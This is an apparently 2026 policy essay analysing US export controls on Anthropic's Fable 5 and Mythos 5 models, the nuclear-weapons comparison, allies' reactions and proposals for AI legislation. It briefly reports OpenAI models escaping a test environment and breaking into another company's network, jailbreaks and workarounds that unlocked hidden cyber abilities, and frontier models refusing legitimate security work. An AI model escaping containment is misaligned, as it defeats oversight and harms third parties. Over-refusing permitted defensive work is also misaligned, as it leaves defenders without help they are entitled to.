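In *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein called the technology profoundly dangerous and thought it unclear whether defenders would protect so many vulnerable systems in time. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* pointed out that Mythos had carried out a simulated break-in that would have taken a person ten hours, and argued that such models can now transform every stage of an attack, not just the search for flaws. Attackers who used to need a team could manage with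 far fewer people, while defenders would take as long as before to make repairs.

The effects of a launch are also hard to undo. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off within an evening, but it could not take back any attack code people had saved, any answers a rival had collected for distillation, or any knowledge of flaws that people had found with the model. An unnecessary pause loses the company sales and goodwill, but it is easy to end. So an official who thinks a serious gap is even moderately likely has a reason to stop access first and investigate afterwards.

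A criminal usually reveals a flaw by using it, but a foreign intelligence service may keep it secret for years. The lack of known attacks in the three days before the shutdown is therefore not very reassuring.

Amodei put the argument about speed better than the government did. He wrote in his early June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that AI can go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses in the several years that Congress can take to act. If he is right, waiting for a statute means having no control over AI in the years that matter most. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, quoted a senior White House official making much the same point about the government's action on 12 June: "This was not something we wanted to do, but our hands were tied."

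I think this is a good argument for pausing Fable 5 for a few days, but a less convincing one for pausing Mythos 5, which only approved organisations could use. If officials distrusted one of those organisations, they could ask Anthropic to remove it, as they had done before.

The argument also depends on how much harm a pause prevents. Suppose officials estimated a 5% chance of attacks costing $100 billion (these numbers are invented). Preventing the attacks would be worth $5 billion. But if attackers could get 90% of the same help from models that stayed online, the pause would be worth only $500 million.

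### The nuclear comparison

John Ratcliffe's phrase "digital nuclear weapons" suggests that governments should control these models roughly as they control warheads. The best version of the comparison comes from an essay in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy. The essay concedes that no software exploit has killed people on the scale of a nuclear weapon, but argues that the two are alike in the power to coerce. Nuclear weapons let a state coerce others without first defeating them in battle, and Mythos could give nearly anyone a coercive power that only the strongest governments used to have.

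**Scale of harm.** The comparison is weak here, at least for today's models. A cyberattack can close hospitals and stop payments, and people may die, but the victims can usually restore their systems. A country can also display a missile as a threat without losing it, while an attacker who reveals a software flaw gives the target a chance to repair it. Flaws are therefore better suited to spying and sabotage than to open threats.

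In June, Amodei made a milder comparison, likening current models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He thought the most powerful systems might come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", perhaps relatively soon.

**Scarce materials.** A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few countries can make. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) describes a useful similarity between these materials and the advanced chips that developers need to train and run large models. The comparison is fair, but it supports controls on chips, which the United States already had and which the June restrictions did not affect.

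AI models are in one respect harder to contain than nuclear weapons, because someone who steals a model's weights can make as many copies as they like. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) similarly contrasts nuclear fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread cheaply once their weights are out. But the remedy is to guard the weights, which customers of Fable 5 never received.

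**Defensive uses.** Unlike keeping warheads from a hospital, keeping an AI model from it may do a good deal of harm, because the model could find security holes in the hospital's software. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination problems, argues that nuclear inspectors can distinguish the low-enriched uranium in power stations from the highly enriched uranium in weapons, whereas the same AI model serves both civilian and military purposes. The paper concludes that restricting only military AI is structurally impossible. I think that goes too far, because Anthropic's classifiers and its vetting of Mythos users do separate some dangerous uses from harmless ones, though imperfectly.

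Private citizens do not own nuclear weapons, and the government would not give them to approved companies. Leading AI models did have civilian users. Anyone with an account could use Fable 5, and Lutnick himself soon let a list of American institutions use Mythos 5.

**Rivals' access.** Restricting American models can delay rivals' access to similar abilities, but not prevent it. In June 2026, the security experts who signed Alex Stamos's *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* thought Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones. They also suspected that the Chinese government had better models in private, though this is a guess and the argument holds without it.

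The nuclear comparison can still be useful if people do not take it as a blueprint. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the academic literature, found that researchers often use nuclear history for lessons about what to avoid. For example, they read the failure of the Baruch Plan, America's 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy, as a warning against arrangements that lock in one side's technological advantage.

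### Weaker models could do the same

The most common technical objection is that weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, matched in tests what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5. The open letter's signatories also denied that the finding involved an offensive skill. As they understood it, the model was judging whether a piece of code was insecure, which any model must be able to do to write secure code.

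Officials replied that Fable 5 had more hidden capabilities. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), some administration officials believed that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

If that is true, the objection fails, because the weaker models lack those abilities. But Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report, described no such abilities, and nobody has published what the other five companies found. For now, the objection holds for what Amazon is known to have found.

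### Nationality as a test of danger

An American criminal can misuse Fable 5 as easily as a foreign one, and most foreigners are no threat. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the order "baffling" because the administration favoured exporting advanced AI chips to China while barring Britons from the best American models. His post appears in *Tech World Reacts to Trump Controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos* (2026).

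The usual reply is that the order was not meant to target people by nationality. Another IAPP article describes it as a contested safety intervention "carried out through the wrong instrument", and says it applied to foreigners because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. That explanation fits the report that Lutnick wanted the models offline for everyone.

I think this explanation is probably right, but it is awkward for the government, because defending the shutdown this way means giving up the reason in Lutnick's letter, which was the danger of foreign military intelligence. A better defence of a nationality rule would be that American courts can more easily punish misuse by people in the United States. That might justify extra checks on customers abroad, but not excluding an engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, whom the police can find as easily as anyone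 else.

### Tools for defenders

Security experts worried more about what developers would do next than about losing Fable 5 for a few weeks. Stamos told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research." If the government might punish a company for a model that can find vulnerabilities, the company has a reason to remove that ability, even though defenders rely on it and Chinese developers are unlikely to remove it from their models.

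The immediate loss was smaller than some protests implied. Defenders still had other models, and the signatories noted that Fable 5's refusals had already become a joke in the field. Losing Mythos 5 mattered more, especially to defenders abroad, who waited longest to get it back.

Some evidence supports the longer-term worry. In a letter of 4 August, five Democratic senators cited an incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). That company had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American frontier models refused too much of the work.

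The senators thought the incident showed that the government could not be passive about such models, and also that companies might be "overcorrecting" because they did not know what the government wanted. The first point seems stronger to me. American developers had made their models cautious about security work before the order, so the refusals alone do not show that the government caused them. The more restrictive classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 to end the controls is a clearer case of the government's influence.

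### Allies and foreign customers

Foreign governments and businesses learned in one evening that they could lose access to an American model without warning. Politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands said this was a wake-up call and described access to frontier models as critical infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Many did not directly blame the United States.

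AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reported that European politicians across party lines called for AI sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign systems. They included Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Emmanuel Macron's party, and the nationalists Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners and that Europe should strengthen its technological sovereignty, according to a report on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC (2026). In South Korea, Kim's *Mythos Export Controls?* (2026) ran under a headline asking whether the United States saw its allies as enemies.

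IAPP's article counters that the order was not aimed at Europe, since the models were as unavailable in the United States as in France or Japan. That was a good answer for two weeks. But when the government found a way to restore access for some users on 26 June, it chose only American institutions, which made the allies' complaint much stronger.

The five senators feared that customers would turn to Chinese models. They pointed out that the share price of a Chinese AI developer already on a US export blacklist had roughly doubled after the order. One share price is weak evidence, because Chinese models were also improving quickly at the time. CEPA, a think tank focused on US-European relations, also thought the shutdown had helped Chinese competitors. Foreign customers seem more likely to keep a second supplier ready than to abandon the best models altogether.

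### Rules that nobody can read

When the government restricts one company through a private letter, other companies have to guess which rules apply to them. The bipartisan House group that wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asked what "principled distinctions, if any" the department was drawing among advanced models (Duncan, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*, 2026). Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, complained that political appointees were making the decisions instead of experts, and that companies were "left guessing on how to comply" (CyberScoop, *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order*, 2026).

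In their August letter, the senators raised questions that a rule would have to answer. They asked how the government would distinguish an isolated jailbreak, a vulnerability that a company can repair, and a capability that is too dangerous to allow. They also asked what chance a company would have to submit technical evidence or appeal, and what law allowed officials to ask a company to change a model while raising the prospect of export controls. They requested answers within 30 days.

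The case for private letters in an emergency is that BIS can send one in hours and that a public explanation of a serious jailbreak could help attackers use it. But officials can keep the technique secret and still publish the standard by which they judge it. The senators allowed for this by asking for an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary. In June, Just Security similarly called for public guidance on the threat, the steps needed to remove it, and the likelihood that other models would face the same treatment.

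Anthropic may have had some notice. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear that Fable 5 would be the first test case for the president's new executive order. But the order made reviews voluntary and its framework did not yet exist, so such notice would have been of little use.

### Whether the administration singled out Anthropic

Democrats in Congress suspected from the start that the order was about more than security. Angus King, an independent senator from Maine who sits with the Democrats, told CyberScoop he was "a little skeptical because of their otherwise announced antipathy to this company". Warner also raised the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Republicans were mostly careful. Mike Rounds, who chairs the Senate Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, withheld judgement until he was briefed, and Rand Paul declined to comment. Andrew Garbarino,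 Thompson's Republican counterpart, said the administration was right to treat AI hacking as a national security issue, but warned against a response that hurt American companies, allies or defenders.

No public document, and no named official, links Lutnick's order to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The suspicion rests on inferences from these facts:

| Fact | Why it suggests targeting | Another explanation |
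|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military use. | Parts of the administration were hostile to Anthropic before Fable 5 came out. | Another department issued the June order, after a report from Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic. |
| Lutnick sent Anthropic a binding order, while OpenAI got a request. | A rival received gentler treatment. | GPT-5.6 was not yet public, and OpenAI agreed to the request. |
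| OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 publicly after British testers had found universal jailbreaks. | Officials had reacted far more severely to a lesser jailbreak of Fable 5. | Officials may have considered Fable 5's hidden abilities more dangerous, or learned something from June. |
| The administration called the security researcher who assessed Amazon's findings for Anthropic a "radical Democrat", according to Axios. | Officials saw a technical dispute in party terms. | They said so after the order, while defending it from criticism. |

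A senior administration official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls and that its conduct had created a lack of trust. Another official claimed that Anthropic had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to the company denied there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

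David Sacks also presented the problem as one Anthropic could fix. He said the administration valued the company's technical abilities and that the issue "should be easily resolved", as quoted in IAPP's earlier article.

The restriction on OpenAI is the best evidence that the government was not simply pursuing a vendetta against Anthropic, since OpenAI had no comparable feud with the government and still had to go through a customer-by-customer approval process. The quick end to the controls on Anthropic is further evidence. But officials themselves gave Anthropic's attitude as part of the reason for the controls, and a company's attitude does not affect how dangerous its model is. If officials acted partly because they no longer trusted Anthropic, earlier disputes could easily have affected their patience with the company.

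My best guess is that the security concern was real and the bad relationship made a drastic response more likely. There is little public evidence for the stronger claim that the administration used Fable 5 as a pretext.

Anthropic had little reason to press the accusation itself because, as Bove pointed out, open conflict with the administration could have interfered with its plan to sell shares to the public.

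### No control, voluntary tests or a law

Before 2026, leading figures in the administration wanted almost no control over AI. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and Sacks has spoken of a "doomer industrial complex" (Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*). By June 2026, Sacks supported export controls on Anthropic.

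The president's executive order took a middle course by making the reviews voluntary. The leading developers went a little further on 29 September, when they signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). A voluntary arrangement is quick to set up and easy to change, but a company can leave when it disagrees with the result. The government then has to give way or find some other power, as it did on 12 June.

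Many critics of the order wanted a law rather than an end to all control. The open letter's signatories disagreed about whether the government should regulate AI. If it did, they wanted scientific tests developed with industry and academics, a democratic process for making the rules, time for companies to fix problems, and no more intervention than public safety requires. The five senators asked the administration to work with Congress on a law.

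OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals in late spring. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the proposals differ over what happens when a model fails a test. OpenAI's evaluator could not block a launch, but Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse one. Much of what OpenAI's plan needed, such as definitions of the thresholds and institutions to do the assessing, did not exist yet.

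Amodei modelled Anthropic's plan on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain amount of training computation for four dangers:

- cyberattacks;
- biological weapons;
- loss of human control over AI systems;
- automated research that speeds up the other three.

Under Amodei's proposal, the government could stop a model only because of the dangers it lists and only in light of the outside assessment. Lutnick's order concerned one of those dangers but came without a public assessment of this kind, so Amodei can consistently support a blocking power and object to the order. Officials could also misuse a statutory power, and Amodei's essay does not explain how to guard against political favouritism. The right to challenge a decision in court would probably be the most important protection.

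By 4 June, before the order, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte signed the letter questioning Lutnick two weeks later.

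A Senate plan came closer to what Anthropic had asked for. In September, Republican majority leader John Thune was negotiating a bill with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests.

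### Amodei's November proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei asked for more in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law with five elements:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders must test the models and audit the companies.
3. Evaluators must work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
4. A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors without people directing the work.
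5. The government must be able to slow the development of the most advanced models.

According to VandeHei and Allen, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training as well as releases. The June restrictions began only when a model was on sale or close to it, and would have done nothing about dangers inside the company during development.

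Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely.

He also wants a federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas, and he does not want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with both positions but considers even Anthropic's best safety practices badly inadequate (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Letting states exceed the federal minimum conflicts with the Senate draft as Stan described it, so Anthropic and the negotiators could agree on a blocking power and still disagree about the bill.

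Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve themselves, often by burdening smaller competitors. He argued that a large developer can spread the fixed costs of audits and evaluators over one family of models with enormous revenue, while a business that makes many small custom models would have to pay them repeatedly.

Sacks had made a more specific complaint in October about a bill that he said Anthropic had written. It would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations as a frontier model, and he predicted that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). The threshold is a tenth of the one in the Biden administration's abandoned export rule, and a fixed threshold covers more companies each year as computing gets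 cheaper. This is a good objection to the threshold, but Congress could meet it by setting a higher one or raising it over time. Sacks said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

Amodei had answered the general charge in August, after Sacks accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI" (DMVs are the state offices that issue driving licences). He thought some people in Silicon Valley saw all regulation as regulatory capture, while others saw it as a check on corporate power, and that both views were too simple. He added that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies, according to Fortune (2026).

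A company can benefit from a rule and still be right that the rule is needed, so Anthropic's motives matter less than Sacks implies. His own views are also a little hard to reconcile, since he supported an order that took away a company's best products overnight without a hearing but opposes a law that would tell companies in advance what to do. He could reply that the order burdened one large developer, while a law might burden hundreds of small ones.

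Anthropic's competitors have also moved towards supporting regulation. On 30 November, the day Amodei published his plan, Sam Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, said that week there was "no path forward without regulation".

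None of this had produced a law by early December. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have joined the calls for a bill, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). A bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and he has dismissed calls for regulation.
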